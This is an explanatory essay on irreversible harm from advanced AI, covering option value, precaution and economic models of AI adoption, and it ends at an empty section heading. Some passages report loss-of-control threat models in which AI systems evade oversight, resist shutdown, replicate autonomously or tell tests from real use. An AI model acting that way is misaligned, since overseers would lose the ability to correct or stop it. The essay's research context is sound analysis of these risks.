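# Irreversible harm from advanced AI and responsibility to future generations

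## What makes a harm irreversible, and how could AI cause one?

Some harms that researchers fear from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be permanent. A company can withdraw a faulty medical chatbot and compensate the patients who followed its advice, but nobody could reverse human extinction. People might also be unable to regain self-government if their rulers no longer needed their work, taxes or obedience. Many of the people who would suffer these losses have not been born yet. Economists and lawyers developed much of the relevant theory for forests, endangered species and the climate. Philosophers came to the same problem when they asked what living people owe future generations and who may risk other people's lives.

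The AI in question is mostly general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Nobody had built a superintelligence by late 2026, but frontier systems had already found critical flaws in core internet infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture text that gives its author's views and not the company's. In a company statement from the same season, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that its models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, and that in September it had paused training and evaluation of the most capable ones for safety and security work.

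### Decisions, harms and the cost of undoing them

An irreversible decision is a choice that removes later options, whether or not it does harm. An irreversible harm is a loss that nobody can undo, or that people could undo only with more money, effort or time than anyone could or would spend. One act can be both, as when loggers clear an ancient forest, but either can occur without the other. Parents who have a child cannot take the decision back, and mostly do not want to. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human AI, calls the creation of AI systems that are more like sovereigns than tools a "momentous and irreversible decision", yet he allows that such systems might treat people well. He objects that the future would belong to them either way. Climate change is an irreversible harm that no single irreversible decision causes. No one tonne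 of carbon dioxide removes later options, but some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries and the total builds up. Harm builds up in a similar way in one of the AI scenarios below, so a rule that tells regulators to watch for a single decisive step could miss it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. People can often return developed land to its earlier state, at considerable expense, and even lost forests can grow back, but nothing can bring back the people whom air pollution kills. Many harms fall between these extremes because reversing them is physically possible but practically hopeless. A forest that takes three centuries to grow back, for example, will not return in the lifetime of anyone who saw it fall. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds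 losses that people can do something about, but not enough. Which harms are irreversible can also change over time. Sunstein grants that future generations will almost certainly be richer and know more, so they may be able to repair harms that are beyond repair today, provided that earlier generations have left them enough options.

Time runs one way, so any act is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough, as Sunstein concludes. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can't get back the afternoon's work, and a highway built in May has used that land in May even if a later government removes it. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it calls for no special policy. Sunstein calls permanence "a kind of amplifier" because it raises the stakes of a large loss but adds little to those of a small one.

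Whether a harm can be repaired depends on its scope as well as its size, because help usually comes from outside the damaged area. A flooded city rebuilds with money and engineers from elsewhere, but if a loss covered the whole world, there would be nowhere unaffected to send help. An irreversible step is also a special problem for people who expect to know more next year than they do now.

### Sunstein's two conceptions

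Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversibility have two things in mind. One, which he takes from environmental economics, is the loss of an option. Suppose officials do not know how bad or how likely a loss would be, but expect to find out. If they take an irreversible step now, they cannot act on bad news later, whereas if they wait, they can still take the step. It is therefore worth giving up some money or other benefits to keep the choice open. Economists call the value of the information one can still act on "quasi-option value". Sunstein's example is marriage, where people will do far more to keep their freedom before the wedding if divorce is difficult than if it is easy. On this account, this reason for waiting disappears if there is nothing left to learn, even if the step is permanent.

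The other conception comes from environmental ethics and concerns things that nothing can replace. When a species of tiger dies out, people cannot make up for the loss with more of something else. An artificial watercourse does not replace a wild river, because people valued the river partly for its origin and history. Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable, but he denies that this means they are infinitely valuable. People will spend only a limited amount to save a species, just as they will to see their friends.

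Concern for options supports spending extra to stay flexible, while concern for the irreplaceable supports no particular policy. Decision-makers who share the second concern should still keep in mind what kind of thing they are giving up. Sunstein thinks the option account fits climate change best and the irreplaceability account fits the extinction of species. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) also applies both accounts to medicine and public health.

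Neither conception implies that we should simply stop, because every option can involve irreversible losses. Nuclear power cuts emissions but creates permanent hazards, and firms cannot recover the money they sink into pollution control. Similarly, if patients die while a useful AI system awaits approval, those deaths are irreversible too.

### How AI could cause a permanent loss

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the broadest scientific survey of these dangers, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They find that scams, blackmail and other criminal uses of AI are well documented, but that the gravest outcomes are much more uncertain. The evidence is therefore generally strongest for harms that a society can survive and correct.

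Human extinction is permanent because nobody would be left to reverse it. It even strains the option account, since an option has value only if somebody will be around to use it. Writers on the subject imagine that AI systems pursuing their own goals, or people using AI to make weapons, could cause extinction. There is some indirect evidence about weapons. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Giving novices such help is still far from causing extinction. Figures for the overall danger are personal judgements. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reported in late 2026. The same article quotes Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a theoretical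 physicist at the University of New Hampshire, who denies that superintelligence is coming at all. There is no record of past cases against which to check either view.

Humans could permanently lose control of AI systems. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its taxonomy on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery. This is sensible because responders can prepare for a costly recovery but can do nothing about an impossible one. The paper also notes that an impossible recovery need not end in extinction. The outcomes would vary in severity, but they would be permanent.

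According to a law firm's summary of Bengio and colleagues' report, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, such an outcome would require systems to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists measurable precursors, including autonomous replication, which could make harm harder to reverse because switching off one copy achieves little if others run elsewhere. According to the same document, present systems already use limited abilities of this type in certain scenarios. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, but caution that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to the real world. Experts disagree widely about how likely the full scenario is. There is evidence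 for the precursors, but the claim that they would lead to an irreversible loss is extrapolation.

Humans could also lose control of AI without a hostile machine. The Singapore document includes cases in which people cede control passively or deliberately release highly autonomous systems, for example by publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. OpenAI concedes that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what they want, if it is vastly beyond their understanding. That argument does not depend on who makes it, though OpenAI's word alone is weak evidence because the company has a commercial interest in limits that would also bind its rivals.

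Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, states and cultures serve human wants partly because people deliberately steer them through votes and purchases but, more importantly, because these systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and labour has received around 60% of US national output for over a century.

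If AI does work better and more cheaply than people, firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that do not, and wages stop being people's main source of income. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich states. Government support for everyone who has lost their wages can then weaken citizens' political position further, because they depend entirely on a state over which they have less influence than before.

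On this account, the loss would be hard to reverse because people would also lose the means of reversing it. Strikes, boycotts and revolts work when somebody needs the people who take part. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call the result "effectively irreversible", and they think extinction could follow if humans no longer controlled enough land, energy and materials to live on. Their case is theoretical. They describe mechanisms, draw historical analogies and propose things to measure, such as the share of output that AI produces, more than they report measurements.

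The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in the story reinforces the danger and none provokes resistance, although the history of technology is full of conflict and unexpected turns. This is a real gap, but Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that economic pressure spills over into politics and culture, where the resistance would have to form. This spillover makes coordination harder, but they don't show that coordination would fail. They and Jedlička disagree largely about whether people would push back while others still need their labour. Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, a state in which nobody can change some feature of society for a very long time, so his critique adds possible futures but doesn't rule out the permanent ones.

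Entrenched rule by a few people would be the most familiar kind of lock-in. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their police and armies, and those people can refuse orders or let a revolt succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated surveillance and automated forces would weaken both checks, and that a government able to predict unrest could suppress it before it had any effect. People who agree on little else share this worry. Aguirre lists concentration of power among the dangers of superintelligence, while Prescod-Weinstein, who expects no superintelligence, sees the danger in authoritarians who control the technology. Tools for mass surveillance already exist. The claim that such rule would be permanent is weaker, because past tyrannies ended and nobody has yet seen one that could do without people to enforce its orders. OpenAI puts its hope in competition among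 many companies, which may prevent one company from dominating but does less to constrain a government that can buy from all of them.

Of the possible irreversible harms, dependence on AI systems that nobody can withdraw is the least dramatic, and its early stages have the most evidence. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. A small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to everything that relies on it, and repairing it after deployment disrupts those services. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would leave fewer people able to step in if the systems were withdrawn. The dependence would be permanent because of the harm that ending it would cause. A hospital, for example, could switch off its systems only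 if it accepted what happened to its patients in the meantime.

People who regard AI as a "normal technology" see less to fear. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes their view that AI will spread as the printing press and the internet did, that society will have time to adapt, and that ordinary policy tools will work. Depending on AI would then be no more worrying than depending on electricity. Present evidence fits either view, because AI is already widely used but the claim that society will be unable to stop using it is a forecast.

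### Probabilities, generations and the questions that follow

The usual way to compare uncertain prospects is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add the products. With outcomes worth *v₁* to *vₙ* and probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*,

EV = *p₁v₁* + *p₂v₂* + … + *pₙvₙ*.

Suppose an AI system has a 99% chance of a gain worth 5 units and a 1% chance of a failure that loses 100 units for every year it lasts. If engineers can repair the failure within a year, the expected value is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95, and the system looks worth having. If the failure lasts ten years, the expected value is 4.95 − 10 = −5.05, and the system no longer looks worth having. If the failure never ends, the answer depends on how many future years one counts and how much weight each gets. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends special precautions against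 catastrophe partly on the ground that people underestimate the expected value of such losses.

The arithmetic requires a probability. Sunstein, following the economist Frank Knight, speaks of risk when people can assign probabilities to the outcomes and uncertainty when they cannot. An insurer who prices house fires deals with risk. Many later writers speak of deep uncertainty when there is no agreed or well-founded probability for the outcomes that matter, and the wide disagreement over loss of control is a fair example. If the 1% in the ten-year example were 0.1%, the expected value would rise from −5.05 to about 4, so the conclusion depends on a number that nobody can check.

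Overlapping generations share part of their lives, as grandparents, parents and children do, and a child born in 2026 may well be alive in 2110. Distant generations will be born after everyone now living has died. People in overlapping generations can bargain with one another, complain and return favors, but distant generations can do none of this with the present one. A sudden extinction would kill the living and keep later people from ever existing, whereas entrenched rule or a slow loss of influence might spare those who brought it about and harm mostly their descendants.

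How should a decision-maker weigh a permanent loss whose probability nobody knows? What do people alive today owe to those who come later, including those who will exist only if things go well? And who has the right to decide? Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to choose whether to build superintelligence, and OpenAI writes that society must decide how much more intelligent than humans such a system should be. OpenAI says it currently makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

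## What is it worth to keep an option open?

The expected-value calculation above compared adopting an AI system now with never adopting it. But a decision-maker can often adopt it later, and may know more by then. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, showed that a now-or-never comparison undervalues waiting when a step can't be undone and more information about its effects is expected.

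Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model for a piece of land that a decision-maker can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Once developed, the land stays developed. The second period's benefits are uncertain at first, but the decision-maker learns them before that period begins. An analyst who replaces those uncertain benefits with their average is in effect making both decisions today. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, did this.

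### A worked example

Suppose a technology yields 10 units in each of two periods if it is safe and −30 in each if it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is 20%, doing without it yields nothing, and both periods count equally. The expected yield is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period. If nobody can learn more about whether the technology is harmful, adopting it now is worth 4 and waiting a period is worth 2, so waiting loses 2 units.

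Now suppose that everyone will know before the second period whether the technology is harmful, but that adoption is irreversible. Adopting now is still worth 4, because the information comes too late to act on. Someone who waits gets nothing in the first period and adopts in the second only if the technology is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Waiting gives up an expected 2 units in the first period and avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 30 = 6 in the second.

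If adopters can withdraw the technology, they should start at once. They get an expected 2 in the first period and then keep the technology only if it is safe, which brings the total to 2 + 8 = 10.

| | Nothing learned | Harm known before period two |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption irreversible | adopt now 4, wait 2 | adopt now 4, wait 8 |
| Adoption reversible | adopt now 4, wait 2 | adopt now 10, wait 8 |

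The option to postpone a decision has value only if the decision is irreversible and waiting would let us learn more (Treich, 2000, *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*).

Being able to withdraw a technology protects people only from harms that stop when they withdraw it. The 10 in the table assumes that the harm does stop. If one period of use instead caused 30 units of damage in each of the two periods, a harmful technology would do 60 units of damage even if people withdrew it, and adopting now would again be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4.

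In the example, someone choosing between now and never should reject the technology only if the chance of harm is above 25%, where the expected yield turns negative. But if adoption is irreversible and waiting allows learning, waiting is better once the chance of harm exceeds one in seven, or about 14%. Between those two figures, the technology is worth having on average, so the now-or-never comparison wrongly leads to adopting it immediately.

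### Two measures of the option

In the example, quasi-option value is 8 − 2 = 6, the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting. If *v* is the yield in the second period and E stands for the expected value,

QOV = E[max(0, *v*)] − max(0, E[*v*]).

The first term is the average result of choosing after the news, and the second is the best result of choosing before it. The difference is never negative, because someone who has heard the news can always do what they would have done without it. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher explains that he and Arrow added "quasi" to distinguish their idea from an older "option value" that did depend on risk aversion and could be negative.

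In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) adds to quasi-option value a "simple option value", the value of being able to adopt later even if nobody learns anything. Here it is 2, since adopting in the second period without news is worth 2 and never adopting is worth 0. The rule is to adopt now only if the project's net present value, its expected gain over never adopting, exceeds the sum of the two option values. In the example, the net present value is 4 and the option values are 6 and 2, so waiting is right. At a 15% chance of harm, adopting now is worth 8 and waiting is worth 8.5, the sum of a quasi-option value of 4.5 and a simple option value of 4. Leaving out the simple option value would reverse the decision.

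Economists who study business investment came to the same problem through finance. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare an investment opportunity to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory has the right to pay the construction cost and receive the factory's future income. Building uses up that right, so the firm should build today only if the expected profit is at least as large as the right's value.

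Dixit and Pindyck measure the option's value as the value of the best plan that allows postponement minus the value of the best now-or-never plan. In the example this is 8 − 4 = 4, which is also the most a decision-maker should pay for the freedom to postpone. Traeger, building on work by Mensink and Requate, shows that this measure generally differs from quasi-option value, although Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent. Quasi-option value is the gain from learning for someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net gain from being able to wait. Both lead to the same decision when used correctly.

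Delay has a drawback in either version. Traeger gives the example of an investment that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Investing today yields an expected net gain of 1. A firm that waits to learn the return will invest only if it is 4, for a net gain of 3, so waiting is worth 1.5 before discounting. If the firm values a unit next period at less than two-thirds of a unit now, it should invest immediately, even though waiting would reveal the return and the investment can't be undone.

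### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

Arrow and Fisher's result holds for all-or-nothing choices, but many choices are about how much to do, such as how much coal a country burns this year. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that, in such cases, expecting better information later does not always favour keeping options open.

His condition concerns how a little more activity today would change future welfare, and how that change depends on people's beliefs about the danger. Better information makes people more confident either that the activity is safe or that it is harmful, so their beliefs spread apart. If the change in future welfare is worse on average when beliefs are spread out than when they stay in the middle, the relationship is concave and people should do less today. If it is better on average, the relationship is convex and they should do more.

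*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains Epstein's main counterexample, which is about saving. A person divides her wealth over three periods, and before the second she will learn what return her later savings will earn. Saving more now keeps more options open. If she doesn't mind consuming much more in one period than in another, the prospect of learning makes her save more, so that she can take advantage of a high return. If she wants steady consumption, it makes her save less, because she knows she will be able to divide her money better later.

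*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies the same analysis to a product that may turn out to be toxic, where the damage depends on total use over time. It compares two economies that face the same risk, but scientists in one will learn more about it. People in that economy have a reason to be less cautious now, because they can cut back later if the news is bad. But their later use will depend on what the scientists learn, so their future exposure is more variable, which is a reason to use less now. Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk.

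Gollier and colleagues find that the prospect of information justifies earlier prevention only if "prudence" is more than twice absolute risk aversion. If *u* is the utility that people get from consumption *x*, absolute risk aversion is −*u*″/*u*′ and measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence is −*u*‴/*u*″ and measures how strongly they save when their future becomes riskier. In the utility functions economists use most, relative risk aversion is a constant γ, so absolute risk aversion is γ/*x* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*x*. The condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. People with γ above 1 should use more of the suspect product today than they would if no research were under way. They may still want to use very little of it, because the result covers only how the prospect of research changes the amount they should use.

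Narain and colleagues think the exceptions are rarer than this suggests. In their simulations, which varied risk aversion and the wish for steady consumption separately, saving fell with learning only when the wish for steady consumption was strong, whatever the level of risk aversion. They also argue that Gollier and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not necessary. Part of the dispute arises because the theorem that Gollier and colleagues rely on covers every possible improvement in information, while a particular improvement can favour caution even where the general condition fails. Two of the three critics, Hanemann and Fisher, helped to develop the original theory, but the simulations support them on the savings problem. The original result stands for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to release a model's weights, but judging the pace of a gradual build-up would require knowing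 much more about people's preferences.

### Precaution can be irreversible too

Firms' investment in pollution control is also hard to reverse. Gollier and colleagues quote the economist Charles Kolstad, who observed in 1996 that a society that learns too late that the damage is low cannot instantly reduce its stock of control equipment. A government can therefore have the same reason to postpone pollution controls as to postpone a dam.

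Which side has the stronger claim depends on how hard each step is to reverse and on what people expect to learn. In the worked example, waiting is worth 4 units more than adopting now, so a decision-maker who could wait only by spending 5 unrecoverable units on precautions should adopt now. Spending less than 4 units would be worthwhile, even with an 80% chance that the technology is safe and the precautions unnecessary.

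Keeping options open sometimes means acting early, because carrying on as usual can be the irreversible step. Treich's example is the ozone layer. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol, which limited the responsible chemicals, until 1987. Treich concedes that in 1974 the probability of catastrophe was low and the cost of cutting emissions would surely have exceeded the expected benefits. He objects that this comparison leaves out the irreversibility of the damage and the knowledge still to come. Governments later adopted the precautionary principle partly for such cases.

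### Can more information make things worse?

We have assumed so far that information does no harm in itself. Kirk (2026), in the preprint *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, argues that it can. He assumes that failure is permanent and yields nothing afterwards, that everyone has the same beliefs about a hidden state of the world and revises them correctly, and that behaviour changes abruptly when those beliefs cross a threshold. People keep the system going on one side of the threshold, but on the other they do something that may destroy it, such as pulling out their money or starting a revolt. More precise information widens the range of beliefs people might end up with, so it can push them across the threshold.

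Suppose depositors leave their money in a bank as long as they think it at least 50% likely to be sound, and they now put the chance at 60%. If they learn nothing more, the bank survives. If they learn the truth, there is a 40% chance that they find the bank unsound and ruin it by withdrawing. Secrecy is safer here only because the depositors started above the threshold. If they had put the chance at 40%, they would have withdrawn without further news, whereas disclosure would have given the bank a 40% chance of survival.

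Kirk also makes the broader claim that transparency and survival are generically incompatible once beliefs can trigger collapse, but his proofs don't establish it. In one, he treats a survival curve whose slope jumps upward at the threshold as concave, but such a kink is convex. In his two-player benchmark, he gives 1 as the limit of a failure probability that tends to 0 on his own assumptions. The narrower point still holds, and it limits the Arrow–Fisher argument. A lone decision-maker can ignore unhelpful news, so quasi-option value cannot be negative for them, but public news can prompt other people to do something irreversible.

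### What the argument needs in the case of AI

The argument supports delaying an AI system only if waiting produces evidence that separates harmful systems from safe ones. The worked example assumes learning by waiting, in which people discover a technology's harms through time and research, without using it widely. Some harms may be discoverable only through learning by use, which requires adopting the technology. In that case, waiting reveals nothing and is worth 2, while adoption is worth 4.

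Waiting for evidence can be worthwhile even if the evidence is imperfect. Suppose that tests detect a harmful technology with probability *q* and never flag a safe one as harmful. Waiting is then worth 2 + 6*q*, which is better than adopting now if *q* is above one-third. Nobody knows *q* for advanced AI, but Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is a reason to estimate *q* lower.

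The evidence must also arrive in time, but a long wait can be worthwhile if the consequences last. Suppose the technology would run for 20 periods instead of two. Irreversible adoption now is worth 20 × 2 = 40, while waiting *k* periods for a certain answer is worth 8 × (20 − *k*), which is more than 40 for any wait shorter than 15 periods. Discounting would reduce the longest worthwhile wait, and so would counting only the people who are alive now. For a gradual harm such as dependence on AI, the loss may become clear only after withdrawal has become too hard.

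Finally, someone has to be free to act on bad news. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a model of when firms should adopt AI, Tewari (2026) repeats a warning from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that a series of decisions is a real option only if the holder has a credible right, a limited downside and a meaningful choice later. Competition can remove that choice. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or for a global pollution problem, and AI developers compete across borders. A laboratory that holds back a system and finds it dangerous has gained little if a rival releases an equivalent one.

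Suppose there is a 50% chance that competition will force adoption in the second period whatever the tests show, and that the tests would expose half of all harmful systems. Waiting is then worth 2 + 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.5, and adopting now is worth 4. Waiting would be worth 4.1 if better tests exposed 70% of harmful systems, or if an agreement among developers reduced the chance of forced adoption to 30%.

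## Should a technology that cannot be withdrawn be adopted slowly?

An economy rarely has to adopt a technology everywhere or nowhere. Banks might use an AI system years before schools or courts do, and a government can influence how fast it spreads. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to different conclusions about the right speed, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how people discover harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about harms by waiting, and recommend a slow start. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replies that if harms show up only in use, the chance to learn about them is generally a reason to adopt faster.

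### A model of learning by waiting

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random at a rate of λ per year. Sectors using the new technology then suffer damage and try to go back to the old one, but each has a probability η of being unable to.

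Let μ be the chance that people give to a disaster that has not yet happened. While nothing happens, μ falls according to

dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. If a technology were dangerous, the danger would probably become apparent eventually, so each year without any sign of it makes the technology a little more likely to be safe. The odds of disaster, μ/(1 − μ), shrink at the rate λ.

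Each sector weighs the extra output it would get now against the risk of getting stuck. Let *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ be the quality of the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ their growth rates, α how well the new one suits the sector, ρ the rate at which people discount the future, and *d* the damage after a disaster as a multiple of *Q*ₙ. The sector should adopt if

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) − (α − *d*)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

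The left side is the extra output per year. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster happens and the sector can't return to the old technology. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses, which is all the output it would have had from the old technology plus the amount by which damage exceeds output under the new one. Dividing by ρ − *g* gives the present value of a stream that grows at rate *g*.

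If η were zero, the right side would vanish, and every sector should adopt as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one, however likely a disaster was, because adopters could abandon the technology if one occurred. The case for delay in this model therefore depends entirely on irreversibility, as it did for quasi-option value.

Suppose α = 1, the old technology is 90% as good as the new one, ρ = 0.05, *g*ₙ = 0.03, *g*ₒ = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5. Solving the condition for *d* gives the level of damage below which a sector should adopt:

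*L* = α + (ρ − *g*ₙ)[(α − *Q*ₒ/*Q*ₙ)/(μλη) − (*Q*ₒ/*Q*ₙ)/(ρ − *g*ₒ)].

If the chance of disaster is 20%, *L* = 1 + 0.02 × (10 − 22.5) = 0.75. Acemoglu and Lensman's main case covers only sectors where damage is at least as large as output (*d* ≥ 1), so none of them should adopt the technology. If the chance is 5%, *L* = 1 + 0.02 × (40 − 22.5) = 1.35, and sectors with *d* below 1.35 should adopt it.

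The new technology is improving faster than the old one, so waiting means giving up more each year. With this widening gap in quality included, the damage threshold for adoption reaches 1.35 after a little under seven years without incident, when the chance of disaster has fallen from 20% to about 11%. If the gap stayed at its starting level, a sector with damage just below 1.35 would have to wait about 16 years, until the chance had fallen to 5%.

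Adoption is slower in Acemoglu and Lensman's own illustration. They assume a 20% chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser misuses. They also assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

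### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

A better technology can warrant slower adoption because faster growth raises the loss if a sector gets stuck with it. For example, a sector with damage of 1.2 when the chance of disaster is 5% would, if stuck, lose 0.2 units a year more than the technology produces, and this loss would grow as the technology improves. Its present value is 0.2/0.02 = 10 at 3% growth and 0.2/0.01 = 20 at 4%. Adding the 22.5 units of old output forgone and multiplying by μλη = 0.0025 gives an expected loss of 0.081 a year at 3% growth and 0.106 at 4%. The yearly gain from adopting is 0.1 either way, so the sector should adopt the slower-growing technology and hold off on the faster one.

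Acemoglu and Lensman give a second reason for slow adoption. When output grows quickly, most of its value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total.

Faster growth also widens the quality gap, which favours adoption. In the example, the first sectors should adopt after about 2.6 years if the new technology grows at 4%, but after 3.4 years if it grows at 3%. From about the fifth year, though, fewer sectors should be using the faster-growing technology. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that there is always a date after which faster growth means less adoption, as long as damages are large and grow with the technology's abilities.

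These conditions change the result. In the abstract of their 2023 draft, Acemoglu and Lensman required only that damages be proportional to productivity gains, but in the published abstract they added that damages must be large. In the published paper, faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where damage is smaller than output. Their *Online Appendix* (2024) also considers damages that stay fixed while the technology improves. In that case, faster growth always favours adoption, which happens much more quickly than in the main model. They think many of the dangers people fear from AI grow with its abilities, since a system that writes better also writes better disinformation. This is plausible for misuse, but they offer no measurements.

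Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the timing of a disaster does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so people learn just as much from a year without a disaster when no sector has adopted it as when every sector has. They defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave to future work the possibility that early adoption itself teaches people something or makes a disaster more likely.

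### If harm shows only in use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, takes up the first of these possibilities. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption yields a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If AI is harmful, the planner's chance of finding out equals the share *x* adopted in the first period. The planner therefore learns for certain whether AI is harmful by adopting it fully, and learns nothing by waiting.

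Suppose the benefit is *b* = 1, the harm is *d* = 4 and the chance of harm is μ = 0.25, and a unit in the second period is worth δ = 0.9 of a unit now. The expected yield in the first period is 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0, so the only reason to adopt early is to gain information.

If adoption is reversible, a planner who discovers harm withdraws AI and gets nothing in the second period. A planner who discovers no harm adopts it fully. There is a 0.75 chance that AI is safe and yields 1, and a 0.25(1 − *x*) chance that it is harmful but nobody has noticed, which yields −3. The value of adopting a share *x* is therefore

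0.9 × [0.75 − 0.75(1 − *x*)] = 0.675*x*.

This rises all the way to *x* = 1, so adoption should be complete.

If adoption is irreversible, a planner who discovers harm is stuck with the share *x* and loses 3 on each unit of it. This happens with probability 0.25*x*, so the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.25*x* × 3*x* = 0.675*x*². The value becomes

0.675*x* − 0.675*x*² = 0.675*x*(1 − *x*),

which is highest at *x* = ½. More adoption makes it likelier that the planner finds out in time, but also leaves less to save.

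The same steps give general formulas. Full reversible adoption is worthwhile if *b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b* is at least zero, which means

μ ≤ (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*),

or about 39% here. Gans's draft of January 2024 prints the denominator as *d* − δ*b*, which would raise the limit to 61%. That must be a misprint, because at a 50% chance of harm full adoption would be worth 1 − 2 + 0.45 = −0.55. For irreversible adoption, the best share, when it lies between 0 and 1 and early adoption is worthwhile at all, is

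*x* = ½ + (*b* − μ*d*)/[2δμ(*d* − *b*)].

The draft's formula gives 0.57 instead of the correct 0.5 in the example. It also gives 33%, rather than about 29%, as the chance of harm above which nobody should adopt irreversibly. Gans's broad conclusions still hold after these corrections.

The table shows how much to adopt in the first period at different chances of harm, with the same benefit, damage and discount factor. The last column assumes learning by waiting, which Gans calls "lab learning", with tests that detect half of all harmful technologies.

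| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 25% | makes no difference | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The models in Gans and in Acemoglu and Lensman agree when the chance of harm is 20%. Adoption then looks worthwhile on average, but irreversibility is a reason to hold back, whether people learn about the harm by waiting or by using the technology. The models differ at 27%, where adoption looks like a bad bet. A planner who learns by waiting does not adopt, but one who can learn only by use should adopt 45% of the technology, even though nobody can undo it, because a good result would justify adopting the rest.

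Waiting for laboratory tests can be better than this kind of experiment even if the tests miss most harmful technologies. In the 25% case, the best irreversible rollout is worth 0.675 × ¼, or about 0.17. Waiting for tests that detect a share *q* of harmful technologies is worth 0.675*q*, so waiting is better if the tests detect more than a quarter of them.

### Which AI harms fit which model?

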